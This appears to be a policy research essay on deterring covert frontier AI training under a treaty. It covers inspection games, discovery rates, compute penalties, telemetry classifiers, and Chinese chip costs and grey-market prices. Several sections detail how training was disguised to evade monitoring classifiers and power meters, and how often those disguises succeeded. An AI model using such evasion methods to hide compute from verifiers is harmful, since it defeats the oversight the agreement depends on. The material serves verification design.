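The company in the worked example gains $3 billion if its run stays hidden and loses $3 billion if it is caught, so the inspector has to visit half the time. If a visit costs $1 million and prevents $50 million of harm, the company cheats 2 percent of the time.

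The second formula doesn't include the operator's punishment, so in this model a harsher sanction reduces the need for inspections but not the amount of cheating. If the sanction doubles from $2 billion to $4 billion, the inspector can visit 37.5 percent of the time instead of 50 percent, but the operator still cheats 2 percent of the time. Cheaper inspections do reduce cheating.

That result depends on the inspector deciding each month whether a visit is worth the money. Michael Maschler showed in the 1960s that an inspector does better by announcing a rate of inspection and sticking to it. If the inspector credibly promises to visit 51 percent of the time, the company loses on average by cheating, so it has no reason to try. Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir call this leadership in *Inspection games* (2002). A treaty could make a similar commitment by guaranteeing the inspection budget and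 choosing sites through a published lottery.

Melvin Dresher had earlier studied an inspector with fewer visits than periods to cover. Suppose the inspector has one visit to use over three months. The operator can cheat once and sees whether the inspector has come. The inspector gains a point for catching a violation and loses one for missing it. If we work backwards from the last month, the inspector's best plan is to give the first and second months a one-quarter chance each of being the month of the visit, and the third a one-half chance. Waiting helps because an operator who has seen the inspector leave can cheat safely.

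Dresher's operator can choose a single moment to cheat, whereas a two-year training run has to stay hidden throughout, whichever months the inspectors choose to check.

### Certainty and severity

When discovery also destroys the prize, as the previous section showed, the probability of discovery matters more than the size of the sanction. Research on crime points the same way. The criminologist Daniel Nagin's review, *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), found much more consistent evidence that the certainty of punishment deters crime than that its severity does. He attributed the effect of certainty mainly to the likelihood of being caught. Making long prison sentences longer seems to deter few people.

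It is uncertain how far this applies to hidden training runs. Most of the research is on ordinary crime by individuals, who often act quickly and care little about what might happen to them in ten years. A government planning a two-year project has time to consider the sanctions. Nobody has done comparable research on treaty violations.

By this arithmetic, severity also matters more for states than Nagin's finding suggests. With a sanction of $100 billion, the state in the example would stop when the chance of discovery reached about 66 percent. If it expected a sanction of $1 trillion, it would stop at 17 percent. With no sanction beyond the loss of the model, it would continue until discovery was practically certain.

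### How a penalty becomes a chance of discovery

An actor that offsets the penalty with more chips also needs more purchases, buildings, electricity and staff. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests that governments could look for chip imports far beyond what a country's declared data centres need, and that banks could flag unusually large hardware purchases. It adds that rough measurements of electricity use may reveal only large violations, which is another reason to expect that a bigger run is easier to find.

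A cheat also risks being reported by the people who help. Baker and colleagues note that how well whistleblower programmes work depends on how many accomplices a cheat needs and how loyal they are. In 1983 the IAEA considered a hypothetical country that took a little nuclear material from each of many plants. Each theft might be too small for inspectors to notice, but the agency thought the scheme unattractive and risky because it would need the cooperation of many operators and their staff. The agency offered no measurements to support this judgement.

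More time simply gives each of these signals longer to reach somebody. If the risk of discovery is constant, the chance that a run comes to light before it ends is:

p = 1 − e^(−hT)

Here T is the length of the run in years and h is the rate of discovery per year. If h = 0.6, the chance of discovery in one year is 45 percent. A project with 200 staff would face that rate if each had a 0.3 percent chance per year of exposing it and there were no other source of risk. The value of 0.6 is an assumption, since nobody has measured h for a hidden training run.

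In this example, the actor keeps its original 20,000 chips and trains for longer to make up for the penalty. The last column includes only discoveries made at least six months before the end of the run, on the assumption that other states need that long to respond effectively.

| Penalty | Length of run | Chance of discovery before the end | Chance of discovery with six months left |
|---|---|---|---|
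| None (k = 1) | 72 days | 11% | 0 |
| k = 2 | 145 days | 21% | 0 |
| k = 5 | 1 year | 45% | 25% |
| k = 10 | 2 years | 70% | 59% |

The state's break-even chance of discovery is (200 − 1) ÷ (200 + 100), or about 66 percent. The compute penalty must be a little over ninefold to raise the chance of discovery to that level, so only the tenfold penalty in the table is large enough. Money hardly affects the decision, since buying ten times as many chips instead of waiting would cost the state another $9 billion but lower its break-even chance only from 66 to 63 percent.

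If others need six months to respond, even the tenfold penalty is too small to deter the state, because the chance of discovery in time is only 59 percent. The penalty would have to be about twelvefold. Open runs and runs with a twofold penalty finish in under six months, so even perfect monitoring would not give others enough time to respond.

The company, with its $4 billion prize and $2 billion sanction, breaks even at a 50 percent chance of discovery, so it would still go ahead at a fivefold penalty if its prize kept its value. But a model usually loses commercial value as competitors improve. If the prize halves with every year of delay, a fivefold penalty reduces it to $2.3 billion, and the company expects to lose about $600 million by cheating. A penalty of a little under fourfold would be enough to deter it.

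All these thresholds depend heavily on the assumed rate of discovery. The next table gives the penalty that deters each actor, again assuming that it trains on the same chips for longer and that any discovery before the run ends is early enough.

| Rate of discovery per year (h) | State | Company, steady prize | Company, prize halves yearly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 55 | 35 | 8.1 |
| 0.3 | 18 | 12 | 5.5 |
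| 0.6 | 9.2 | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| 1.2 | 4.6 | 2.9 | 2.4 |

For the state and for the company with a steady prize, halving the rate of discovery doubles the penalty needed to deter them, so better monitoring can substitute for a larger penalty. Deterring the company whose prize is shrinking depends less on inspection, because delay already greatly reduces what it can win.

If an actor adds chips to save time, its risk depends on how the rate of discovery rises with the number of chips. If the rate rises in proportion, using ten times the chips for 72 days is as risky as using the original chips for two years. But a project with ten times the chips may not be ten times as visible, since some of its staff and sites would be necessary at any size. If the rate rose only with the square root of the number of chips, a tenfold penalty would lead to a 31 percent chance of discovery, and the state would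 go ahead. That relationship matters as much as the penalty itself, and there is no good evidence on it.

### Sampling and the least watched route

Inspectors can find a large training run without examining every chip. Yonadav Shavit relied on this in an early proposal for inspecting AI training, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights they were training, and inspectors would check the snapshots on a random sample of chips against the developer's records.

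Suppose a register lists a million chips and a cheat is secretly using 20,000 of them. Inspectors who examine 149 chips at random have a 95 percent chance of picking at least one of those 20,000. If a fivefold penalty forces the cheat to use 100,000 chips, inspectors need to examine only 29 for the same chance, and with a tenfold penalty they need only 14. This is the most direct way a penalty makes discovery more likely, provided that inspectors can tell what a chip has been used for.

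*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, extends the argument from chips to individual pieces of work. The verifier would ask to check random parts of what the network taps had recorded. The draft borrows the idea of a covert adversary, an attacker who has to stay hidden, from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an attacker fails if caught once, so random sampling needs to catch only one violation. This makes a covert adversary much easier to defend against than an attacker who doesn't mind exposure and can keep trying.

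Governments might fear that such checks would expose their secrets. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration in which the nonprofit OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and the AI company Anthropic inspected code together, then ran it on each other's private data without seeing that data. Harack thinks existing technology of this kind is good enough for commercial models but would not trust it to protect state secrets from a great power.

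Repeated checks help only if they are somewhat independent. A method of forging records that passes one check may pass every check, and the draft accepts that attackers could rehearse on a copy of the system before trying the real one. A more serious weakness of sampling is that a chip missing from the register can never appear in a sample.

A similar dispute arose over the INF Treaty. Belcher (1988), in *INF Treaty Safeguards Unprecedented*, reported that Senator Jesse Helms cited classified estimates that the Soviets might have 300 more missiles than the 650 they had declared. Even a perfect count of the declared missiles would not have settled whether the Soviets had more.

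Combining several kinds of evidence would raise the chance of detection. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, from security features in the chips to national intelligence. If each layer had a 30 percent chance of exposing a run, all six together would have an 88 percent chance. But that holds only for a run that every layer could detect. A cheater will choose the route where it is least likely to be caught, so p should be the chance of detection on that route. If inspectors would find 95 percent of violations at declared sites but only 20 percent at secret ones, p is 20 percent.

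While the technical layers are immature, h depends mostly on staff and spies. The compute penalty makes discovery more likely mainly because more people know about the run and they have more time to talk.

### False alarms and ambiguous findings

A system that finds most violations will also raise some false alarms. The IAEA aimed for a 90 to 95 percent chance of detection and less than a 5 percent chance of a false alarm. Suppose inspectors checked 100 data centres, one of which was the site of a violation, with a 90 percent chance of detecting it and a 5 percent chance of a false alarm at each of the others. On average, they would get about five false alarms and 0.9 genuine ones. Only about 15 percent of alarms would be genuine, so accusing a rival government on the basis of one alarm would be reckless.

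The usual answer is to treat an alarm as the start of an investigation. The IAEA used the 5 percent figure only to decide how many samples to take, and followed up anomalies before drawing any conclusion. It found many anomalies every year, mostly caused by printing errors, faulty instruments and the like, and said it had resolved them all. If further checks cleared all but one in a thousand innocent data centres without clearing any guilty ones, about 90 percent of the remaining accusations would be right.

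False alarms also weaken deterrence, because they reduce the reward for obeying. If a state that obeyed still had a 10 percent chance of being punished over the same two years, its break-even chance of discovery would rise from 66 to about 70 percent. That increase alone would cancel the effect of the tenfold penalty in the example.

Even a thorough investigation may not settle whether a party cheated. The working draft on network monitoring points out that a failed check could mean cheating, a software mistake or a stray cosmic ray. A cheat that expects others to accept a technical excuse has less reason to fear discovery, but the agreement will soon collapse if the verifier treats every fault as cheating. The draft proposes that the parties agree in advance on a series of increasingly intrusive checks, which must end by attributing the failure to either a fault or a violator.

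A state might refuse those checks, so Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could make refusal itself a violation. Similarly, under paragraph 19 of the IAEA's model agreement, the agency's board can report a country to the United Nations if inspectors cannot verify that no diversion has occurred, without having to prove that one has.

The Arms Control Association's *Witness for the Prosecution* distinguishes monitoring, which collects data, from verification, which is a political judgement about whether a country has complied. A government that values good relations with the violator may prefer to call the evidence inconclusive, and better sensors may not change its mind.

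### After detection

In a 1961 article called *After Detection — What?*, the American strategist Fred Iklé argued that a potential violator would consider how its opponents would respond if they caught it. They might doubt the evidence, fear a confrontation or have no useful response. If the violator expected any of these, good inspections would not deter it.

The IAEA agreed that detection might pose no meaningful risk to a state that did not expect effective sanctions. The agency itself could only take steps such as ending assistance, suspending membership and reporting the matter to the UN. It thought the reactions of individual governments would matter most, but they were very reluctant to say in advance what they would do. In a paper on verifying arms control, Ifft calls the response to violations probably the weakest part of verification, citing North Korea, Iraq and Iran.

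Iklé's objection limits what any penalty can achieve through detection. Let a be the chance that other states stop the run and impose the sanction once they know about it. The state in the example then faces an effective risk of a × p. If a is 90 percent, the penalty needed to deter it rises from about nine to 11, and if a is 80 percent, it rises to 15. If a is below 66 percent, no penalty is large enough, because the effective risk would stay below the state's break-even point even if discovery were certain.

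Cold War sceptics thought that American responses to Soviet violations were too weak. The Heritage Foundation's *The Verification Issue* argued that the United States had detected violations without deterring them, citing the development of the SS-25 missile. In *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, Roberts finds little evidence that the IAEA has ever prevented a diversion in time. Defenders can point out that successful deterrence leaves nothing to find, but for the same reason a clean record cannot show that safeguards deterred anyone. The histories of secret weapons programmes, which a later section examines, are more informative.

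An AI agreement could address part of Iklé's objection by setting the response in advance. For example, its members might agree to stop selling chips to any country that refused an inspection. But they would still have to carry out the threat against a country that might be close to finishing a powerful model.

### Assurance and the value of expense

Some people who worked on nuclear safeguards thought the emphasis on deterrence was misplaced. According to a later IAEA booklet, the threat of early detection mattered in very few cases, if any, because countries that accept safeguards generally mean to obey them. Jennekens and Lovett (1989) noted in *The Role of Timeliness in IAEA Safeguards* that many governments were putting more weight on assurance, meaning confidence that others were complying.

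For AI, assurance and deterrence may be hard to separate, because fear of a rival's secret programme is a motive to cheat. Verification could therefore prevent more cheating by reassuring states than by catching them. If inspections convinced the state in the example that its rival was complying, it might value a hidden model at $50 billion instead of $200 billion. A 33 percent chance of discovery would then deter it, and a penalty of a little over threefold would be enough instead of ninefold.

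Making cheating expensive may also be worthwhile even if it doesn't make discovery more likely. According to Belcher, Nitze told the Senate that under the INF Treaty the Soviets could keep a significant hidden force "only at great cost and risk", and with steadily decreasing reliability. Expense and delay burden a cheater even if other governments don't notice the violation, can't agree on the evidence or lack the courage to act. They also limit what a successful cheater can do, because computing power used to overcome the penalty can't be used for a second model.

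The cost of extra chips may be enough to deter a company that has to buy them, even if nobody is monitoring it. The state in the example would keep buying chips until the penalty reached two hundredfold if it were sure that no one would find out or respond.

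## Engineering estimates of the penalty

Engineers' estimates of the compute penalty range from about 1.4 to 12, and only those up to about 3 come from measurements. The penalty depends partly on which chips the actor uses. An actor using chips that the verifier monitors has to disguise the training as other work, which slows it down. Chips that the verifier doesn't know about are usually harder to combine into one efficient cluster.

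### Recognising disguised training

In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether a verifier could recognise training from nine readings that Nvidia chips already take, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. The readings were taken once a second and revealed nothing about the model or its data. They carried out 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, from a laptop processor to Nvidia's B200, and used the readings to build a classifier, a program that sorts examples into categories. AI training made up 867 of the runs, and in 421 of those they tried to disguise it as something else. The other runs either used finished AI models (352) or did unrelated work such as rendering and scientific simulation (185).

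In each of five rounds, the researchers invented new ways to disguise training and then retrained the classifier to recognise them. By the end, the classifier told training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. It missed about 1 percent of training and wrongly flagged about 3 percent of everything else. At that rate, a single check of a million chips that were not training models would produce about 30,000 false alarms.

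The 98.2 percent figure includes disguises that the classifier had already seen, and a real cheat would try something new. Rahman and Tajdari therefore tested the classifier on each of 20 families of disguise after training it without that family. It averaged 92 percent accuracy. The hardest cases came from the last round, in which the attacker could study the internals of an earlier version of the classifier. Some of these attacks fooled that version up to 94 percent of the time. After retraining on other attacks from the same round, the classifier recognised between 43 and 87 percent of those it had not seen.

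Rahman and Tajdari compare this last round to a developer stealing the classifier from the regulator, which they call a disaster scenario. Between rival governments, it could be normal for both sides to know how the classifier works, because neither is likely to accept one it can't inspect. For a treaty, the 43 to 87 percent range may therefore be a better guide than the headline figure.

The results were much better for training spread over several linked chips, which is how companies train large models. The classifier recognised at least 99.6 percent of this training, even when it had not been trained on examples of the disguise. But the tests used groups of at most eight linked chips and models with at most 70 billion weights. Nobody has repeated the test on the thousands of chips that a frontier run needs.

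All these figures assume that the readings are genuine, which today's chips can't guarantee. A verifier would need protection against forged readings, readings swapped in transit, and replacement of the monitoring program. Independent meters could help. In tests on a desktop computer, some disguises made the rest of the machine draw 180 to 230 watts, compared with 68 to 80 for ordinary work, so a meter at the wall could have detected activity that the chip's own readings didn't show.

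### What disguise costs

Rahman and Tajdari infer, without measuring it, that if the readings were secure, a cheat would face a physical trade-off "whose economics are unviable at frontier scale". In training, a model first processes some text, and then a second calculation determines how to adjust its weights. The second step takes about twice as much computing as the first, so training on a given amount of text uses about three times as much energy as running the model on it. They argue that a cheat can shift that energy use around but can't eliminate it without giving up the training.

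This is a good argument that disguise must carry some performance penalty, but it doesn't establish how large. Rahman and Tajdari list the size of the penalty among the questions for future work. In the nearest precedent they cite, research on covert cryptocurrency mining, Gangwal and colleagues also only predicted that hiding would reduce the miners' profits. A claim about economics also needs an estimate of what the hidden model would be worth, which Rahman and Tajdari's paper doesn't give.

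Even a large penalty would make hiding uneconomic only for actors seeking profit. A government that wants a model for its security, or a group that wants to cause a catastrophe, can pay the extra cost and wait for the result. Against these actors, limiting the supply of hidden chips through registers and location checks may matter more than making each chip less productive.

In September 2026, Gargiulo and Kulp published a direct measurement in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They attached a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia H200, so that the readings did not pass through software the owner controls. They disguised training in four ways on 17 openly available models and compared its speed with that of ordinary training. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 percent, so a disguised run needs 1.4 to 3.3 times as much chip time.

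The company in the earlier worked example, which breaks even at a penalty of 3.4, would accept any penalty in this range. But the disguises mostly didn't work. When Gargiulo and Kulp tested a classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three, it caught three of the four at least 99 percent of the time. It missed the fourth in 12 to 52 percent of cases, but a further check cut this to 2 percent or less. Each recording lasted only five seconds, and a real run would give the verifier months of recordings. The penalty of 1.4 to 3.3 therefore applies to disguises that would probably fail, and one that worked could impose a larger penalty.

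The measurements also cover only lost speed. Some disguises limit what a model can learn as well, so their true k would be higher. The models were small, with 4 to 21 billion weights, and Gargiulo and Kulp adjusted models that others had already trained. Training a frontier model from scratch on tens of thousands of chips could involve quite different losses. Their probe also requires the verifier to have physical access to the hardware and probably a continuous presence on site.

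A simpler meter that measures total energy leaves more room to cheat. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) found in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that such measurements can't rule out hidden work equal to at least 41 percent of a chip's declared capacity, and possibly as much as 116 percent. The figure can exceed 100 percent because chips do some kinds of arithmetic faster than others. Further checks and favourable assumptions could lower the upper limit to about 6 percent. If a cheat could devote 41 percent of each chip to hidden training, k would be about 2.4, compared with about 17 at 6 percent. These conversions are rough because an operation that escapes the meter isn't necessarily useful for training.

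### Training on chips outside the register

Rahman is less reassuring about unmonitored chips. In one modelled case, a 10²⁵ FLOP run outside monitored clusters cost about three times as much as ordinary training. The simulation's efficiency figures imply a k of about 4 for an equally good model in that case, and about 12 for a run ten times larger. Because the penalty changes with the size of the run, there may be no single figure even for one way of cheating.

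The simulation extrapolates far beyond published runs of this kind, the largest of which used about one-twentieth as much computing as the 10²⁵ case. Some of its assumptions favour the cheat, such as ample training data and chips that never fail. Others have turned out to underestimate what a cheat could do, and Rahman had to change one by nearly a factor of ten after a run published in 2026 did better than expected. A penalty that looks adequate when governments sign an agreement could be too small a few years later if research on efficient training continues.

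Rahman thinks these costs are unattractive today but that developers "may be willing to pay the price" if regulation gets in their way. This is plausible, since current rules give companies little reason to hide training runs. But it is a judgement about how developers would behave, which the simulation doesn't test because it covers only hardware and algorithms.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Rahman works, has proposed a treaty to halt risky AI development that would require even quite small clusters of AI chips to be listed on an international register. In April 2026 it widened the definition of a cluster to make hidden runs harder. According to MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026), the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many sites. Rahman's paper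 also gives a fivefold increase in sites, but estimates that the cost rises by only about 50 percent for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP.

For a state, the additional sites matter much more than the money. Without them, the discovery rate of 0.6 a year assumed earlier gives a 45 percent chance of discovery within a year. If the rate rose in proportion to the number of sites, that chance would be 95 percent. If it rose only with the square root of the number of sites, the chance would be 74 percent.

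MIRI similarly argues that such an operation would be very unlikely to stay secret, because technicians would have to visit every site and any of them might report it. Rahman's own ratings are more cautious, putting the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes at high against private actors but low against states, because a programme run by one country can't easily reach insiders in another. Rahman rates short-notice on-site inspections medium against both. The fivefold increase in sites may therefore expose a company much more reliably than a government.

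### The target of 1,000

Some proposals aim for a penalty of about 1,000. These would let owners use monitored chips to run existing models but restrict the chips so tightly that training on them became impractical. The reason for such a large number is that a state has many chips and could turn all of them to cheating. Let u be the share of its chips that is unmonitored, and suppose those work at full efficiency while the rest suffer the penalty k. If the two groups simply add up, the state keeps at most this share of its training capacity:

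u + (1 − u) ÷ k

A penalty on monitored chips does not affect unmonitored ones, so the unmonitored share sets a floor on the compute available for a hidden run. The table applies the formula to a state with a million H100s. If the state used them all openly, it could in principle complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in about three days.

| Unmonitored share (u) | Penalty on monitored chips (k) | Training capacity kept | Time for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP |
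|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 10.1% | 29 days |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 0.2% | 4 years |
| 5% | 10 | 14.5% | 20 days |
| 5% | 1,000 | 5.1% | 57 days |

When 0.1 percent of chips are unmonitored, raising the penalty from 10 to 1,000 cuts the state's remaining capacity by a factor of about 50. When 5 percent are unmonitored, the same increase cuts it by a factor of less than 3, and the state can still finish the run in two months.

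Monitored and unmonitored chips contribute equally when k = (1 − u) ÷ u, where k is the penalty and u is the unmonitored share. That penalty is 999 when the unmonitored share is 0.1 percent and 19 when it is 5 percent. Raising the penalty further, even to infinity, could at most halve the remaining capacity, so a verifier would do better to look for the unmonitored chips.

The target of a thousandfold penalty comes from discussion of Plan A, the policy recommended in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*. In that scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until 2040. An unmonitored share of 0.1 percent is at the optimistic end of the estimates for the plan, so a penalty this large is worth pursuing only if the search for hidden chips goes very well.

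It is also far from clear that engineers can achieve a penalty of 1,000. According to *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?*, existing prototypes of such restrictions might hardly slow training, while stronger versions could probably delay AI development by at least a year if governments introduced them early enough. The largest penalty Gargiulo and Kulp measured is about 300 times smaller than the target. But they were testing a way to monitor chips, not restrict them, so their result doesn't show that 1,000 is out of reach.

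The formula could overestimate or underestimate the state's remaining capacity. If the unmonitored chips had a threefold penalty of their own, a 5 percent share would provide only 1.7 percent of the state's original capacity. But if monitored chips could do part of the work for the unmonitored ones, the state would keep more than the formula gives. Using every chip to cheat would also interrupt ordinary services, which other countries would probably notice, so few states could use their full remaining capacity for long.

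### From a cost to a decision

A compute penalty deters a hidden training run only if someone decides against the run because of it, and none of this engineering work studied such decisions. Rahman and Tajdari call the economics unviable, predicting that a cheat would be deterred, while Rahman suggests that developers may accept the penalty. Both are predictions that don't rest on evidence about what developers have done.

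Other researchers assume how an adversary decides whether to comply. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) assumes the kind of covert adversary described earlier, which complies only when detection is likely. This is sensible when designing a security system, but a real government might comply under weak monitoring because it wants the agreement to survive, or cheat under strong monitoring because it expects no serious response.

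Measuring k more precisely would not establish how large a penalty deters hidden training runs, because the break-even penalty depends heavily on how much the model is worth to the actor, which tests on chips can't measure.

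## What companies and governments pay today for less efficient computing

Chinese AI developers already pay extra for computing, though not to hide it. The United States has restricted exports of Nvidia's most powerful chips to China since 2022, so developers there use weaker Chinese chips, buy smuggled American ones or rent computing power abroad. Their response is the nearest thing to a natural experiment on the compute penalty, because computing costs them several times what it costs their rivals.

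Export controls are only a partial match for a compute penalty, because they mostly raise the price of computing rather than the amount a developer needs. Both affect the developer's bill in the same way, so a price factor can stand in for k when estimating expense. But a higher price doesn't always make the developer easier to detect. Chinese chips need more space and electricity for the same work, as a hidden run would, but a smuggled Nvidia chip costs more without being any easier to spot in use.

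### Huawei's chips against Nvidia's

Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend chips, while Nvidia's comparable GB200 NVL72 links 72. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, the Huawei system has almost double the computing power but draws 4.1 times as much electricity, so it uses 2.5 times as much electricity per operation. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* puts this last figure at 2.3 times.

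Whole data centres show a similar gap. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, uses 170 megawatts and cost $6.4 billion, or about $79,000 and 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that an American site with Nvidia chips had the computing power of 1.1 million H100s in August, used 946 megawatts and had cost $35.8 billion, or about $32,000 and 0.85 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. The Huawei site therefore needs about 2.5 times as much money and electricity for the same computing power. These estimates are based on satellite images, cooling equipment and chip specifications, so they reflect the hardware's rated performance rather than its measured output.

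In practice, the gap is probably wider because Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Cunningham (2026), in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*, assumes that large training runs on Ascend chips achieve 30 percent of peak speed, based on a result Huawei reported. If so, and if the H100 achieves the 40 percent assumed earlier, the cost factor would rise from 2.5 to 3.3.

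Nvidia's B300 can do 6.75 times as many low-precision operations per second as Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950. Epoch AI puts the advantage at about 3.4 times per dollar, assuming the Ascend costs $20,000 against $40,000 for the B300. Huawei has not published a price. In Cunningham's model, which allows for communication delays and failures, one Nvidia chip does the frontier training work of eight to ten Ascends. At the same prices, Ascends for the same work would cost four to five times as much.

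| What an actor using Huawei chips needs more of | Arithmetic | Penalty factor |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity per operation, on paper | 1.87 ÷ 0.81 watts, or SemiAnalysis's figure | 2.3 to 2.5 |
| Capital per H100-equivalent, on paper | $79,000 ÷ $32,000 | 2.5 |
| Capital, adjusted for training efficiency | 2.5 × 40% ÷ 30% | 3.3 |
| Spending on the newest chips, for training | 8 to 10 chips × $20,000 ÷ $40,000 | 4 to 5 |
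| Number of chips, for training | Cunningham's model | 8 to 10 |

A state concerned about money would look at the factors of 2.5 to 5, but an inspector would be more interested in the need for eight to ten times as many chips.

### What developers do when they can choose

Chinese developers train on Nvidia chips when they have the choice. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI expects them to keep preferring Western chips for at least the next few years and to accept the drawbacks of Chinese chips when they can't get Western ones. According to SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek R2 model release reportedly held back by faulty Huawei chips* (2025), three people told Reuters that DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, had been encouraged to use Huawei chips for its R2 model and had to delay the release after struggling to train on them. The company reportedly never completed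 a training run on the Huawei chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site. Tom's Hardware reported that DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips for training and kept Huawei's Ascend chips for running finished models.

DeepSeek's difficulty was reliability, which a penalty factor doesn't capture. A developer can plan for chips that are five times less efficient more easily than for a training run that keeps failing.

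Since then, the chips or the engineers have improved. Huawei said DeepSeek used its chips for some of V4's training but did not specify which part, according to The Jakarta Post's *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* (2026). The delivery company Meituan says it trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on more than 50,000 Chinese chips. Nobody outside the company has verified this, but Cunningham considers it feasible and estimates that the run took about 10²⁵ operations and 1.7 million chip-days. H100s at 40 percent of peak speed would have needed about 290,000 chip-days, so by that estimate Meituan used roughly six Chinese chips in place of each H100.

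Meituan accepted a large penalty, but it also designed its LongCat model to need less computing. The model has 1.6 trillion weights and uses only about 48 billion at a time. According to Cunningham, using them all would have taken 33 times as much computing. A developer or state evading a cap on training might respond to a penalty in the same way, by hiding a smaller run instead of giving up.

Having less computing also delays developers. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that a 16-fold American advantage in training compute would put Chinese models about 13 months behind. Chinese developers are thought to recover about half of that time by training on the outputs of American models. If each doubling of the disadvantage adds the same delay, a tenfold penalty would put a developer about 11 months behind, or five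 to six months with training on a rival's outputs. Companies have evidently found it worthwhile to compete despite delays of that length.

Few of the companies and governments that use less efficient computing have chosen it over a cheaper lawful alternative. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028, partly because it can't buy the computing it needs elsewhere and partly because of pressure to use Chinese technology. By contrast, a company tempted to hide a run would usually have a better alternative, such as training a smaller model openly on the best chips.

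### What the Chinese state pays for self-reliance

Beijing has added its own limits on foreign AI chips to the American restrictions. Heffernan, in *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, cites two Reuters sources who said regulators told new data-centre projects with any state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. The government has also urged companies to avoid the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. In both cases a state chose to make its own industry less efficient for strategic reasons, which is closer to accepting a compute penalty to hide a training run than anything a company has done.

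Government electricity subsidies have reduced the cost, though probably not by much. In November 2025, the Financial Times reported that local governments in provinces such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting electricity bills by up to half for large data centres using Chinese chips. At an assumed $0.08 per kilowatt-hour, powering one H100-equivalent at the Horinger site costs about $1,470 a year, so halving the price saves about $735. The equipment costs $79,000, or $15,800 a year if it lasts five years. The subsidy therefore covers about 4 percent of the yearly cost of equipment and electricity, and lowers the overall penalty from about 2.5 to 2.4.

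Electricity subsidies may matter more for older chips already in place, because their purchase price is a sunk cost. The subsidies also show that the state isn't short of electricity. Heffernan says China added more than eight times as much generating capacity as the United States in 2025. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, a Spanish account of the Horinger estimates, identifies chips as the bottleneck.

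China funds its chip industry on a larger scale. Its third national semiconductor fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), and a separate AI fund started in 2025 with 60 billion yuan. Not every developer benefits directly. The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting*, which is unconfirmed, quotes Liang as saying that the government won't give him "a single cent".

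The purchase rules and funds suggest that a government will accept a 2.5- to 5-fold penalty for years to stop depending on a rival. But Beijing expects the penalty to shrink as its industry improves, and it gets factories and engineers in return. The extra computing in a hidden run produces nothing lasting, so a government might be less willing to keep accepting the penalty. On the other hand, self-reliance is a general aim, and a government might accept a much larger penalty for one model that it thought would decide a war.

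### Prices on the grey market

The prices of smuggled chips are the most direct evidence of what buyers will pay. In July 2025, a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips cost about 50 percent more in China than in the United States, according to a Financial Times investigation described in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. By April 2026, a server with eight of the newer B300s cost nearly twice the American price, according to a Reuters report in The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. The premium had grown again by the middle of the year, when the price reached $1.1 million, according to Thubron's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*.

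By late autumn, the price had almost tripled. Sellers in Shenzhen quoted the Washington Post $3 million to $3.4 million, according to Tom's Hardware's *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China*. Freedom Bunker's *Nvidia B300 Servers Hit $3 Million In China’s Grey Market* (2026) cites a similar figure that resellers gave the South China Morning Post.

| Date | Price in China | Price in the United States | Penalty factor | Source |
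|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 (B200) | $420,000 to $490,000 | Not given | 1.5 | Tom's Hardware |
| April 2026 | $1 million | $550,000 | 1.8 | The Standard |
| June 2026 | $1.1 million | $400,000 | 2.8 | Thubron |
| November 2026 | $3 million to $3.4 million | $500,000 to $600,000 | 5 to 6 | Tom's Hardware |
| December 2026 | $3 million | $770,000 to $1.2 million | 2.5 to 3.9 | Freedom Bunker |

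The last two rows give nearly the same Chinese price but different American ones, so the Chinese price could now be anywhere from 2.5 to 6 times the American price. The rise within China is clearer. A B300 server that cost about 4 million yuan in late 2025 now costs about 22 million, and one reseller said they had long been out of stock. Some companies did give up on buying, since The Standard mentions buyers in April who could no longer afford a server and were looking to rent one.

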